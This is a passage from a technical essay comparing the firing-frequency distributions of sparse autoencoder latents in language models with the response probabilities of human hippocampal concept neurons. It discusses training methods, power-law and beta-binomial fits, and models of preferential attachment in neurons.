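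Fitting a single curve to all of A/16 would include the artefact as the rare end of the feature distribution and exaggerate the skew in any comparison with neurons. A power law would also fit the whole range poorly, because its histogram is flat or slopes steadily in one direction, with no separate peaks.

Bricken and colleagues found no single satisfactory measure of an SAE's quality, and they used the histograms as one guide when choosing training methods. They looked for many recovered features and for features that fired very rarely. Their published distributions therefore come partly from a search for SAEs with many rare features.

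### Dead latents

A latent can die during training if its encoder weights drift until no input activates it. The ordinary loss then stops updating it, so it tends to stay dead. Bricken and colleagues dealt with this by *resampling*. At four points in the first tenth of training, they looked for latents that hadn't fired in the previous 12,500 steps. They reset each one to point towards an input that the SAE was reconstructing badly, with encoder weights small enough that it would at first fire only weakly and on similar inputs.

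The check covers about 102 million activation vectors, since each step uses 8,192. A latent with a frequency of 10<sup>−7</sup> fires about ten times in that many, so the check would almost never count it as dead. The ultralow cluster may have survived partly because its latents still fired often enough to pass this check, though too rarely to learn much. Longer training did kill more of them. Bricken and colleagues warn that some latents are dead for practical purposes but not counted as dead.

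Newer SAEs often use an *auxiliary loss*, which trains the dead latents to reconstruct whatever the active latents got wrong. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) uses SAEs to decompose embeddings, which are vectors that each summarise a whole passage of text, so it counts firing per passage or query, not per token. In SAEs with 9,216 latents, of which 64 were active at a time, the auxiliary loss reduced the average number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38. Without the auxiliary loss, allowing more latents to be active also lowered the share of dead latents, from 29% with 64 active to 14% with 128 and 4% with 256.

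*Qwen-Scope* also uses an auxiliary loss and reports a negligible number of dead latents in almost all its SAEs. The share of dead latents therefore depends largely on the training method, so it isn't comparable to the share of silent neurons in the hippocampus, which is very uncertain but doesn't depend on a researcher's choices.

Definitions of "dead" also vary. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) reports no dead latents, where a dead latent is one that doesn't fire for a million tokens. A latent that fires about once in ten million tokens would usually count as dead by that definition, but almost always as alive if the threshold were 100 million tokens.

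### Rarer features in wider dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues found that wider dictionaries contained more features and rarer ones. They took this as a sign that they had not yet found all the features in their model, even though it had only one layer.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, give a simple model that predicts this. In the model, each feature is either present or absent and needs one latent. Each time a feature occurs, it adds 1 to the loss if it has no latent, and only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$, which is less than 1, if it has one. Adding a latent for a feature that occurs with probability $p$ therefore reduces the average loss by $p(1-\lambda)$. The best use of $N$ latents is to assign them to the $N$ most common features.

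In this model, the lowest frequency in the dictionary depends on how many latents the designer chose. The histogram leaves out any language model features rarer than that, as happened with some concepts in a large SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet. The histogram can therefore fall off at the rare end even if the distribution of the language model's own features does not.

In the model, a latent's frequency can also differ from that of the feature it helps represent. Some features may vary continuously, like a position on a circle. When Michaud and colleagues trained L1-penalized SAEs on points from a circle, the SAEs covered it with many latents, each active on one arc. With more latents, each fired less often, though the circle was just as common. In a simulation that included one very common continuous feature that was easy to keep subdividing, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million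 features. Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave like this, since nobody knows the true frequencies or shapes of the features in a language model.

Studies that use artificial data have to assume a distribution of firing rates. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark for testing SAEs on features with known properties, uses a default in which firing probability follows a power law in feature rank, on the grounds that concepts in natural data follow power laws. It notes that SAEs have trouble learning very rare features, while very common ones dominate the reconstruction error.

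### The average frequency is a design choice

In a TopK SAE, exactly $k$ latents are active on each token, so $T$ tokens produce $kT$ firings. If the dictionary has $M$ latents with frequencies $p_1, \dots, p_M$, then

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i = \frac{k}{M}$$

For SAEs that don't fix the number of active latents, the same identity holds with the average number in place of $k$. The average frequency is 0.0039 both for an SAE with 64 active latents out of 16,384 and for one with 256 out of 65,536. The text-to-speech study measured an average of about 0.0078 for an SAE with 32 active latents out of 4,096, as the identity requires. This confirms that the SAE was working as intended but gives no information about the speech model.

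The average firing frequency varies widely between released SAEs. *Qwen-Scope* uses 50 or 100 active latents out of a total of about 32,000 to 131,000, which gives averages from 0.0006 to 0.003. *Gemma Scope 2* has targets ranging from 10 active latents out of about a million to 150 out of 16,384, so its average varies by a factor of almost 1,000. One *Qwen-Scope* setting, 50 out of 32,768, gives 0.0015, which is close to the mean response probability of 0.0016 that Magyar estimated for the hippocampus. The match is a coincidence that comes from using round numbers for the SAE's settings.

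The identity doesn't determine how evenly the latents share the firings, which depends partly on the training method.

### How the training method affects the shape

An L1 penalty grows with the strength of each activation, so weak activations add little to the loss. A latent can therefore be slightly active on many tokens, and each of these counts as a firing under the usual definition. As a result, two L1-trained SAEs with similar strong activations could have quite different frequency histograms.

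TopK keeps only the $k$ largest latents for each token, so whether a latent fires depends on the other latents' values as well as its own. If fewer than $k$ latents are useful for a token, weak ones can fill the remaining places, and if more than $k$ are useful, TopK removes some of them. TopK also has no penalty for a latent that fires on half of all tokens, as long as it is among the $k$ largest each time.

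*JumpReLU* gives every latent its own threshold and sets any value below it to zero. Training adjusts the thresholds along with the other weights, using a penalty on the number of active latents, known as *L0*. The penalty is the same for weak and strong firings, so training favors eliminating firings that contribute little. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) compares JumpReLU with BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the total number of firings across a batch of tokens. The paper argues that because BatchTopK can't adjust thresholds separately for each latent, it probably makes some latents fire too often and others too rarely at the same time over some range of L0 values. If so, the number of active latents affects the shape of the distribution of firing rates as well as its average.

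*Gemma Scope 2* uses JumpReLU with more direct control over frequency. Its penalty grows with the squared distance from a target number of active latents $L^\star$:

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L^\star}\,(L_0 - L^\star)^2$$

A second penalty applies to latents that fire very often. McDougall and colleagues eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens by using an aggressive version of this penalty. This deliberately removes the top of the firing-rate distribution, even though Sun and colleagues found that such dense latents often carry real information.

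These SAEs also use *Matryoshka* training, in which the first part of the dictionary has to reconstruct the activations reasonably well on its own, then a larger part that includes the first, and so on. This encourages the SAE to put broadly useful latents early. McDougall and colleagues found that early latents fired considerably more often than later ones, although the order was not strict. Some of the inequality in firing may therefore come from the training objective. Measuring how much would require comparing SAEs that differ only in whether they use Matryoshka training.

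### A power law in Gemma 2?

Peter and Søgaard fitted power laws to SAE firing frequencies. They trained three TopK SAEs on 50 million tokens of activations from the second layer of Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters. The SAEs had about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents, with 64, 128 and 256 active per token, so the average firing frequency was 0.0039 in each. They ranked the latents from most to least active and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of frequency against the logarithm of rank.

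The slope gives the *rank exponent* $s$ in

$$p_r \approx C\,r^{-s}$$

where $p_r$ is the frequency of the latent at rank $r$. The rank exponents were between 1.00 and 1.20, and the curve was somewhat less steep for larger dictionaries. Peter and Søgaard describe the power law as approximate and limited to the middle of the range. At the rare end, frequencies fell much faster than the line predicts. A rank exponent is a different quantity from a density exponent, so the value of 1.00 here doesn't mean that the curve resembles Magyar's fit for the hippocampus, with its density exponent of 0.83.

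The fits had $R^2$ values of 0.87 to 0.89, where 1 would mean that all points lie exactly on the line. These values are weak evidence for a power law, because ranked frequencies can only go down and almost any falling curve gives a fairly high $R^2$. If frequency fell exponentially with rank, which is very different from a power law, a straight-line fit over all ranks would still have an $R^2$ of about 0.75. Half of all latents lie in the last factor of two in rank, so if Peter and Søgaard fitted the line to all the latents, their exponents partly describe the steep end of the curve and not just the middle.

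The power law can't hold for the most active latents either. The identity for the average requires the frequencies to add up to 64. For $s = 1$ and 16,384 latents, the sum of $1/r$ over all ranks is about 10.3, so $C$ would have to be about 6.2. The most active latent would then have a frequency of 6.2, but no frequency can exceed 1, so the curve has to flatten there.

The same reasoning applies to whether the small sample caused the sharp fall at the rare end. Suppose the frequencies follow the power law wherever it gives values below 1, equal 1 elsewhere, and still add up to 64. The rarest latent would then fire about 45 times in 100,000 tokens if the exponent is 1.00, and about 20 times if it is 1.20. These results also hold for the other two dictionaries, which have the same ratio of active latents to dictionary size. A latent expected to fire 20 times will usually fire between about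 11 and 29 times, and the chance that it never fires is about two in a billion. If tokens were independent, 100,000 of them would therefore be enough to show the power law continuing to the last latent.

But a rare latent often fires in bursts. Suppose a latent fires 45 times in each document on its topic and never in others. A sample in which it would be expected to fire 45 times contains one such document on average, but has a 37% chance of containing none. The latent would then have a measured frequency of zero and be missing from a logarithmic plot. Other latents would have measured frequencies that are too low, and ranking latents by measured frequency would group these at the end of the curve and make it steeper. Bursts could therefore cause some of the fall, perhaps much of it.

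The fall could also be real. A latent with a frequency of one in 100,000 would fire only about 500 times during training on 50 million tokens, which may be too few for it to become useful. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activation vectors, in which a latent with that frequency would fire 80,000 times. To help separate the two explanations, researchers could count firings in Peter and Søgaard's SAEs over 100 million tokens from many documents. If the fall remained, sampling could not be the main cause. The larger sample would also show how far the frequencies fall, because the original sample is too small to tell a latent that fires once in a million tokens from one that never fires.

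### Newer SAEs

Google DeepMind (2025) released *Gemma Scope 2* on 19 December, with SAEs for Gemma 3 models of 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its histograms are more useful than Peter and Søgaard's for studying latents that rarely fire, because they cover about 500 times as many tokens. Across model sizes and layers, most latents fire rarely, and the distributions have long tails. McDougall and colleagues don't fit a curve to the histograms, so there is no exponent to compare with the human data. The penalty on frequent latents would also affect any fit among the latents that fire most often.

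The text-to-speech study likewise describes a smooth distribution with a long tail and no large group of latents near zero. It's unclear why the ultralow cluster of the 2023 histograms is absent, because the study differs from the 2023 work in several ways. It uses speech instead of written text, TopK instead of L1, and a dictionary of only 4,096 latents.

*Visual Words Meet BM25* (2026) fits power laws to an SAE for images. It counts the share of images in which each latent is active, which is closer to how neuroscientists count responses to pictures. Across seven image collections, between 0.25% and 1.83% of the latents that fired at all were active in more than half of the images. The rank exponent ranged from 1.20 to 2.32, with $R^2$ from 0.92 to 0.97. The SAE settings were the same throughout, but the collections covered different subjects, such as birds, cars, food and textures, so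 the choice of stimuli can matter as much as the choice of SAE. It could also matter for neurons, and Magyar's fits come from one set of experiments with pictures of mostly familiar people, places and things.

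## Putting the two distributions on one scale

Response probabilities for neurons are measured per picture, and firing frequencies for latents are measured per token. Comparing them requires deciding what counts as a trial, how often each concept comes up, how strong a response must be to count, and which units to include. Some of these choices shift the whole distribution up or down, and others change its shape.

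### Pictures, tokens and passages

A picture in a screening session shows a whole person or thing, whereas a token may be a comma or half a name. If each token still counts as one trial, the number of responses depends mostly on which SAE is used. The hippocampal recordings contain 304 responses from 1,194 units over 97 trials. If 1,194 latents each fired on one token in 100,000, a session of 97 tokens would produce 97 × 1,194 × 0.00001, or about one response. In Peter and Søgaard's SAEs, the average latent fires on 0.39% of tokens, so 1,194 latents with that average rate would produce about 450 responses.

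A passage about one thing is closer to a picture. Suppose a latent responds to a passage of $n$ tokens if it fires anywhere in it, and that it fires on $m$ tokens, on average, in the passages where it fires at all. Its response probability per passage is then

$$q = \frac{np}{m}$$

where $p$ is its firing frequency per token. With 1,000-token passages and $p$ = 0.00001, $q$ is 1% if each firing falls in a different passage. If the latent fires 50 times whenever its topic comes up, $q$ is only 0.02%. For 1,194 latents and 97 passages, that is the difference between about 1,160 responses and 23.

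An SAE for images shows the same effect. In *Visual Words Meet BM25*, a vision model divides each picture into 729 patches, and 16 of the SAE's 18,432 latents (0.09%) are active on each patch. If all latents fired equally often and independently, about 47% of them would be active somewhere in a given picture. The actual figure is about 17%, because some latents fire much more often than others and because a latent that fires on one patch tends to fire on several.

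The paper then keeps only the 16 latents with the highest total activation in each picture. After this filter, between 527 and 3,240 latents are active at least once in a given image collection, so at least 82% never respond. The active ones respond to between 0.5% and 3% of pictures on average. These numbers follow from the decision to keep 16 latents per picture, although they closely resemble those for MTL neurons.

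Long passages also compress the top of the distribution. If firings were independent, a latent that fired on one token in 9,500 would respond to 10% of 1,000-token passages. Any latent that fired on more than one token in 330 would respond to at least 95%, so latents with very different token frequencies would all have response probabilities near 1.

*Latent Terms* (Clavié, Lee and colleagues, 2026) may show some flattening of this kind. The researchers trained SAEs on models for document search and counted how many documents in MS MARCO, a large collection of web passages, activated each latent. The most active latents formed a pronounced saturated group. Below that group, frequency roughly followed Zipf's law, in which frequency is proportional to one over rank, but it fell less steeply than it does for ordinary words.

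*Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) trains its SAE on one vector per passage, so each latent is either active or inactive for the whole passage and no conversion from tokens is needed. The latents' frequencies across documents also follow a heavy-tailed distribution. Frequent latents tend to represent abstract concepts, such as definitions, while rare ones tend to represent specific concepts, such as financial benchmarks from around 1960.

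### Equal showings and everyday frequency

In a screening session, every picture appears equally often. In ordinary text, some people and things come up thousands of times more often than others. Let $h_{ic}$ be the probability that latent $i$ responds to a passage about concept $c$, and let $w_c$ be the share of passages about that concept. With $M$ concepts in total, the latent's response probabilities are

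$$q_i^{\text{text}} = \sum_c w_c\, h_{ic} \qquad\text{and}\qquad q_i^{\text{screen}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_c h_{ic}$$

Suppose one latent responds to a single city that is the subject of 1% of passages, and another responds to 50 obscure villages, each the subject of 0.02%. Both respond to 1% of ordinary passages. In a screening session that presented 10,000 concepts once each, the first would respond once and the second 50 times.

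In an extreme case, a dictionary has exactly one latent for each of 10,000 concepts, and the concepts' frequencies follow Zipf's law. On ordinary text, the most active latent would fire 10,000 times as often as the least active. In the screening session, every latent would respond exactly once, so there would be no skew.

The skew across neurons reflects how many things each neuron responds to, whereas the skew across latents also reflects how common those things are in text. This is probably the most important difference between the two measurements. Rescaling frequencies can't correct it, because each latent needs a different correction depending on what it responds to.

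Screening sessions don't sample concepts evenly either. Reber and colleagues' study used 100 pictures, ten from each of ten categories. A neuron that responded to every animal would respond to 10% of these pictures, but to only 1% of a 100-picture set with a single animal.

Choosing pictures that have already produced responses has a larger effect. Niediek and colleagues, in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, retested their patients with at most 12 pictures that units had responded to that morning, and about 24% of units responded to at least one. In Reber and colleagues' study, 16% responded to at least one of 100 pictures. The two studies used different response rules, so the gap isn't entirely due to the choice of pictures.

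### What counts as a response

The stricter response rule for neurons is hard to copy for latents, because latents have no resting activity between stimuli.

One could use a latent's values on random text as its baseline and require a response to be five standard deviations above the average. Suppose a latent is either on, with value 1, or off, and is on for a fraction $f$ of the text. Its average is $f$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, so a firing passes the test only if

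$$\frac{1-f}{\sqrt{f(1-f)}} \ge 5, \quad\text{which means}\quad f \le \frac{1}{26}$$

The rule would count every firing of a latent that fires less than about 3.8% of the time, and none from a latent that fires more often. This would remove the top of the distribution and leave the rest unchanged.

The current neural criterion has a milder form of this problem. Niediek and colleagues compare a unit's spike count for one picture with its counts for the other pictures, in standard deviations. They accept a difference of only one standard deviation if the rise over the pre-picture baseline is very clear. By the same algebra, an on-off unit can still qualify if it responds equally to up to about half of the other pictures, but no more. Applied to latents, this criterion would exclude the densest ones.

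A more neutral threshold for latents is a fixed share of each latent's maximum activation, such as half. If this removed the same proportion of firings from every latent, their frequencies would all shrink by the same factor and the distribution would keep its shape. In practice the proportion probably varies between latents, so a comparison should report results for several thresholds.

### Which units to include

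Leaving out silent units raises the average response rate, about sevenfold in the hippocampal data. Of the two usual kinds of fit, it affects only the beta-binomial, where the number of silent units helps determine $a$. The other fits a slope to a logarithmic plot of frequency against rank, where silent latents don't appear.

Dead latents would only modestly affect such a fit. Suppose a set of latents matched the hippocampal counts exactly, and someone then added enough dead ones to make up 29% of the total, as in one of the SAEs described earlier. With $b$ fixed at 66, $a$ would fall from 0.17 to about 0.12 and the density exponent would rise from 0.83 to 0.88.

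The recordings miss neurons that fire no spikes. To imitate this, one could include only latents that activate at least weakly during the session, then count only their strong activations as responses. Weak activations would stand in for the background spikes that reveal a neuron's presence.

Restricting the comparison to units that stand for one concept would leave few latents. Clavié and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro label all the latents in one of their dictionaries. About 10% responded to a single narrow idea, such as buying, regardless of the words used. About a third responded to a particular word, and most of the rest to a broad topic.

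### Converting between exponents

To convert a rank exponent $s$ into a density exponent, start with the rank law, $p_r = C\,r^{-s}$. The latent at rank $r$ has exactly $r$ latents at or above its frequency. Solving for $r$ therefore gives the number of latents with frequency at least $p$:

$$N(p) = \left(\frac{p}{C}\right)^{-1/s}$$

The density is the rate at which this number grows as $p$ falls:

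$$-\frac{dN}{dp} \propto p^{-(1+1/s)}$$

A rank exponent of $s$ therefore corresponds to a density exponent of $1 + 1/s$. A rank exponent of 1.0 gives a density exponent of 2.0, and 1.2 gives about 1.8. For a density exponent $\alpha$, each tenfold range of frequencies contains $10^{\alpha-1}$ times as many units as the tenfold range above it.

| Data | Rank exponent | Density exponent | Units in each lower tenfold step, relative to the one above |
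|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus, one neuron per unit (Magyar) | none | 0.83 | 0.7 |
| Hippocampus, some units with two neurons (Magyar) | none | 0.89 | 0.8 |
| Gemma 2, about 16,000 to 65,000 latents (Peter and Søgaard) | 1.00 to 1.20 | 2.0 to 1.8 | 10 to 7 |
| Gemma Scope, 16,000 latents (Michaud and colleagues) | 0.74 | 2.4 | 22 |
| Gemma Scope, 32,000 latents (Michaud and colleagues) | 0.57 | 2.8 | 57 |
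| Seven image collections (*Visual Words Meet BM25*) | 1.20 to 2.32 | 1.8 to 1.4 | 7 to 3 |

Under Peter and Søgaard's law, for every 1,000 latents with frequencies between 0.001 and 0.01, there are 7,000 to 10,000 with frequencies between 0.0001 and 0.001. Magyar's fit implies only about 700 to 800 neurons with response probabilities in the lower range for every 1,000 in the upper range.

No positive rank exponent $s$ can match the neural fit, because $1 + 1/s$ is greater than 1 and the neural exponent is below 1. If $a$ is 0.11, each tenfold drop in response probability in the power-law part of the beta distribution covers about 22% of the remaining neurons. Response probability therefore falls almost exponentially with rank at first, then even faster. Under a rank law with $s = 1$, each tenfold drop in firing frequency covers nine times as many latents as all the more active ones combined.

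The Gemma Scope figures come from an appendix in which Michaud and colleagues try to estimate how quickly the frequencies of a model's features fall with rank. They fitted the slopes between ranks 100 and 10,000, which leaves out the most active latents and the steep end of the curve. This may be why their exponents are lower than Peter and Søgaard's, although the SAEs also differ in other ways.

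The appendix also mixes up exponents. Michaud and colleagues define $\alpha$ so that frequency falls with rank as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. Slopes of 0.57 and 0.74 therefore give $\alpha$ values of −0.43 and −0.26, which their model doesn't allow. They instead take the slopes to imply an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7.

### How far the choices could move the exponents

Many of the possible adjustments replace each frequency $p$ with roughly $p^\kappa$ for some power $\kappa$, which multiplies the rank exponent by $\kappa$. If an adjustment scales every frequency by the same factor, $\kappa$ is 1 and the exponent doesn't change.

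For example, rare latents may be more tied to particular topics and so fire in longer bursts. Suppose common latents fire on two tokens in each passage where they are active, and latents a thousand times rarer by token count fire on 20. Counted by passage, the rare latents are then 10,000 times rarer, so $\kappa$ is 4/3. A rank exponent of 1.1 rises to about 1.5, and the density exponent falls from 1.9 to 1.7, slightly closer to the neural value.

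A stricter threshold could have the opposite effect. Suppose it removed 90% of the firings of the most active latents but none of the firings of latents that fire 10,000 times less often. Then $\kappa$ would be 3/4, and the density exponent would rise from 1.9 to 2.2.

Lowering the density exponent even to 1.1 would require a rank exponent of 10, and so a $\kappa$ of about 9. The response probability would then have to scale as the ninth power of token frequency, and neither bursts nor thresholds could plausibly cause that. Weighting concepts equally could change the exponent much more, since it removed the skew entirely in the example with one latent per concept.

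The exponents also describe different ranges. The power law in Magyar's fit applies below a response probability of about 1.5% per picture, and the straight section of Peter and Søgaard's curve can't extend below about one token in 5,000. With 1,000-token passages and independent firing, all the latents in that section would respond to at least 18% of passages, so the two power laws would not overlap. If the rarest of these latents fired in bursts of 50 tokens, they would respond to about 0.4% of passages, which is within the range of Magyar's power law.

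Peter and Søgaard's frequencies fall faster than a power law below the straight section of the curve. As the curve against rank gets steeper, the density exponent approaches 1, and it can drop below 1 if the curve keeps steepening. The rare end of the SAE distribution might therefore resemble the neural fit better than the part with a published exponent does. But their sample of 100,000 tokens is least reliable for these rare features.

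### A simulated screening session

A better comparison would give a language model something close to the test that the patients took. One could draw 97 people, places and things at random from a long list, write a short passage of the same length about each, and run the model on the passages. A latent would count as responding to a passage if its highest activation there exceeded half its maximum on a separate sample of text. The experimenter would then choose 1,194 latents at random from those that fired at all and count how many passages each responded to.

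Patients see each picture six times because neurons respond differently from one showing to the next. A model normally computes the same activations every time it processes the same passage, so one run is enough. Using six different passages about the same person would instead test whether the latent responds to the person or to the wording.

The resulting counts would have the same form as the hippocampal counts, so the same beta-binomial formula would apply. If all the latents in an SAE with 32,768 latents fired, they would provide 27 separate samples of 1,194 latents, and the variation among these samples would show how precise such a fit is. The comparison should also include other distributions, especially the two-group model and the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the response probability is normally distributed.

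The hippocampal counts already give some idea of which distributions such a comparison can tell apart. The table shows the published beta fit alongside rough maximum-likelihood fits of two alternatives. One is a lognormal with a median of one picture in 1,700 and a standard deviation of 1.8 in the natural logarithm. The other is a power law with a density exponent of 2, similar to Peter and Søgaard's, between a sharp lower limit of about one picture in 2,300 and an upper limit of 1.

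| Pictures responded to | Recorded units | Beta-binomial | Lognormal | Density exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,019 | 1,023 | 1,017 | 1,014 |
| 1 | 113 | 104 | 118 | 132 |
| 2 | 30 | 36 | 30 | 24 |
| 3 | 17 | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 or more | 8 | 7 | 12 | 12 |

Over one to four responses, $\chi^2$ is about 2 for the beta-binomial, 3 for the lognormal and 15 for the power law. The power law predicts too many units with one response and half the recorded number with three. The neurons therefore don't seem to follow the law published for latents, at least in this simple form. The beta and lognormal distributions fit about equally well, which supports Magyar's expectation that other continuous distributions would also fit.

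Testing more passages would distinguish the three models. With 10,000 passages, the beta distribution predicts that 43% of units would never respond, the lognormal predicts 14%, and the two-group model predicts almost none. Researchers can easily run a language model on that many passages, which would be hard to do with a patient.

The longer session would also test the statistical method used for neurons. A researcher could fit the beta-binomial to the responses of all the sampled latents to the first 97 passages, then compare the fitted distribution with the frequencies measured over all 10,000. If the fit predicted poorly for latents that rarely fire, there would be reason to distrust its estimates for neurons that rarely respond too.

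Researchers can now repeat the counting for neurons with a threshold they choose themselves. *Dataset of human-single neuron activity during a Sternberg working memory task* (Kyzar, Kamiński and colleagues, 2024) provides spike times for 907 neurons from screening sessions, along with the pictures shown. Each patient saw 54 to 64 pictures, six times each. Researchers could use these data to fit each patient separately, which the pooled 2008 counts do not allow.

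But this dataset has drawbacks. The experimenters chose the pictures based on each patient's interests, and some of the neurons are in the frontal lobe. Because there are so few pictures, the smallest nonzero response rate is 1.6% to 1.9%, higher than in the 2008 data.

Kyzar and colleagues call a neuron a "concept cell" if its firing differs significantly between pictures and is significantly higher for its best picture than for the rest. They don't require it to respond to the name as well. At the 5% level, about 45 of 907 neurons would pass the first of these tests by chance. A fitted distribution should therefore use responses recounted from the spike times, not these labels.

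Magyar's fits already provide the neural half of this comparison. No published study seems to have run the simulated session, in which an SAE is given one passage per concept and every concept is equally common.

### Whether the shapes match

Both distributions are sparse and skewed, but their published power laws differ. As firing frequency falls, the number of neurons in each tenfold range shrinks slowly, while the number of latents grows several times over.

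The two groups could still follow the same kind of curve, because a density exponent describes only the part of the curve to which someone fitted it. For a lognormal distribution whose logarithm has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the exponent changes steadily with $p$:

$$\alpha(p) = 1 + \frac{\ln p - \mu}{\sigma^2}$$

In the lognormal fit to the hippocampus, the exponent is 2 at a response probability of about 1.5%, 1 at the median and 0.45 at a probability of 0.01%. Fitting the upper part of this curve would give a value like Peter and Søgaard's, while fitting the part just below the median would give one like Magyar's. To tell whether neurons and latents share such a curve, we would need to measure both over the same range, with the same kind of trial and the same weighting of concepts.

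## Finding out what causes the skew

Two populations can have the same skewed distribution for different reasons. Some neurons may be more responsive than others from the start. Or all neurons may start out equal, and each concept a neuron takes on may make it more likely to take on another. The standard versions of these two accounts predict the same distribution of response counts.

An urn of coloured balls shows why. Suppose each neuron has an urn with $a$ white balls and $b$ black ones, where $a$ and $b$ needn't be whole numbers. For each new concept, we draw a ball. If it is white, the neuron responds to that concept. We then put the ball back along with another of the same colour. After $S$ concepts, $k$ of which drew a response, the chance of a response to the next one is

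$$\frac{a+k}{a+b+S}$$

The beta model gives the same formula for estimating a neuron's fixed response probability. In the urn model, the neuron's probability itself rises with each response, whereas in the beta model only the observer's estimate rises. The chance of the next response given the earlier ones is the same in both, so any given sequence of responses is equally likely under both models. Recording more neurons, showing more pictures or noting the order of the responses therefore can't distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires a measurement from before the responses began or an experimental intervention.

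### Preferential attachment

Magyar proposes that new concepts tend to recruit neurons that already respond to other concepts, which is called *preferential attachment*. In the model, concepts arrive one at a time, and each recruits $m$ of the $N$ neurons. A neuron's chance of being recruited is proportional to $\gamma k + 1$, where $k$ is the number of concepts it already responds to. If $\gamma$ is 0, all neurons have the same chance. If $\gamma$ is 10, a neuron that responds to one concept is 11 times as likely to be recruited as an unused neuron, and a neuron that responds to five is 51 times as likely.

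After $t$ concepts, the neurons have $mt$ attachments between them, so their weights add up to $N + \gamma m t$. The chance that a particular neuron joins the next concept is then approximately

$$\frac{m(\gamma k+1)}{N+\gamma m t} = \frac{k+1/\gamma}{t+N/(\gamma m)}$$

This is the urn rule with $a = 1/\gamma$ and $a + b = N/(\gamma m)$. As the number of concepts grows, the share that each neuron responds to approaches a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$.

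Magyar matched the formula to the fits for the four brain regions and estimated that $\gamma$ is between about 10 and 20. Each concept recruits between one neuron in 600 and one in 250, which is the mean response probability. For the hippocampus, $N/(\gamma m)$ is about 67. After about 67 concepts, past recruitment therefore contributes about half of the total weight, and the equal starting chances contribute the rest. After 1,000 concepts, past recruitment contributes 94%.

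Magyar treats the high values of $\gamma$ as indirect evidence that new concepts are more likely to be encoded by neurons already in use. But $\gamma$ is just $1/a$, so it is as uncertain as $a$. It is about 6 in the hippocampal fit with one neuron per unit, and about 143 in the fit that adds ten silent neurons for every recorded one. The counts rule out identical neurons recruited purely at random, but they could still come from neurons with permanent differences in responsiveness and no preferential attachment. Magyar accepts that such differences may also play a part.

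### Place fields in rats and mice

Magyar also points to a similar distribution in rats. A *place cell* is a neuron in the hippocampus that fires when an animal is in particular locations, called the cell's *place fields*. Rich, Liaw and Lee (2014), in *Large environments reveal the statistical structure governing hippocampal representations*, recorded 253 neurons in five rats exploring an unfamiliar track. They extended the track in stages from 3 metres to 48 and counted the fields that formed in each new stretch. They used only neurons they could also identify while the rats slept before and after, so they could count neurons that stayed silent on the track.

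About 35% of the neurons had no fields, and a few had many. The fitted distribution has an average of about 3.5 fields per neuron, so only about 3% would have had none if all neurons formed fields at the same rate. Each neuron seemed to form fields at random places along the track, but at its own rate. The counts fitted a *negative binomial* distribution, which results when the rates follow a gamma distribution. Some of the neurons without fields later formed them in a second new environment, so they were not a separate group that could never respond.

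The beta-binomial approaches the negative binomial when there are many opportunities, each with a small chance of success. The negative binomial's shape parameter $r$ plays the same role as Magyar's $a$. The human and rat distributions belong to the same family, but their skew differs considerably, although Magyar describes them as nearly identical. Rich and colleagues' $r$ for rats is 0.57, whereas Magyar's $a$ for humans ranges from 0.05 to 0.17. The density exponent at low rates is $1-r$, or 0.43, for the rats, compared with 0.83 to 0.95 for the human fits. In terms of preferential attachment, the rat value corresponds to a $\gamma$ of about 1.8. Under this model, a longer track would not remove the difference, because track length changes the average number of fields but not $r$.

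A study of mice gives another reason not to read much into the family of curve. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Single‐Field Evolution Rule Governs the Dynamics of Representational Drift*, imaged hippocampal neurons for up to 56 days while six mice learned mazes. The field counts again fitted a negative binomial. In one maze, place cells had 6.7 fields on average, plus or minus 3.7. If 3.7 is the standard deviation across cells, then

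$$r = \frac{6.7^2}{3.7^2-6.7} \approx 6$$

When $r$ is above 1, rates cluster around a typical value instead of piling up near zero, so there is no power law at the low end. Part of the difference from the rats may arise because the average leaves out neurons with no fields.

Chen and colleagues also found that a field was more likely to be active in one session if it had been active, rather than inactive, in the session before. This is a kind of reinforcement, but it concerns whether an existing field survives, not whether a neuron with many concepts acquires new ones, as in Magyar's rule.

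### Lasting differences in excitability

In the rat study, neurons that fired more in slow-wave sleep, before the rats had seen the track, later formed more fields on it. The correlation was 0.45, so firing during sleep accounted for about 20% of the variance in field counts. Rich and colleagues conclude that the neurons differed before the rats explored the track, but they don't rule out that cumulative advantage also contributed.

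Two experiments suggest what the differences might be. In one, future place cells were already more *excitable* than future silent cells, meaning the same input made them fire more readily. In the other, researchers turned silent cells into place cells by making them more excitable. A neuron's tendency to form many or few fields also carries over from one environment to another, according to *State transitions in the statistically stable place cell population*.

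This is good evidence that rats' neurons are already unequal when the rats enter a new environment, but it doesn't show where the inequality came from. A neuron might be excitable because earlier experiences recruited it. The problem is worse for patients, who have been learning concepts for decades before anyone records their neurons. Preferential attachment over a lifetime could look like a fixed difference between neurons in any single recording session.

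An experiment in animals could test whether the skew comes from fixed differences between neurons or from preferential attachment. Researchers could choose silent neurons at random, make half of them temporarily more excitable so that each forms a field, and wait for their excitability to return to normal. They should choose the neurons at random because those that form fields naturally are probably more excitable to begin with. If the differences are fixed, both halves should then form fields at the same rate in a new environment. Under preferential attachment with a $\gamma$ of 1.8, neurons with one field should form new ones at about 2.8 times the rate of neurons with none.

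### Word frequencies and Zipf's law

The simplest explanation for the skew in SAE latents is that some of the things they respond to are more common than others. Word frequencies in almost all languages roughly follow Zipf's law, so the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common.

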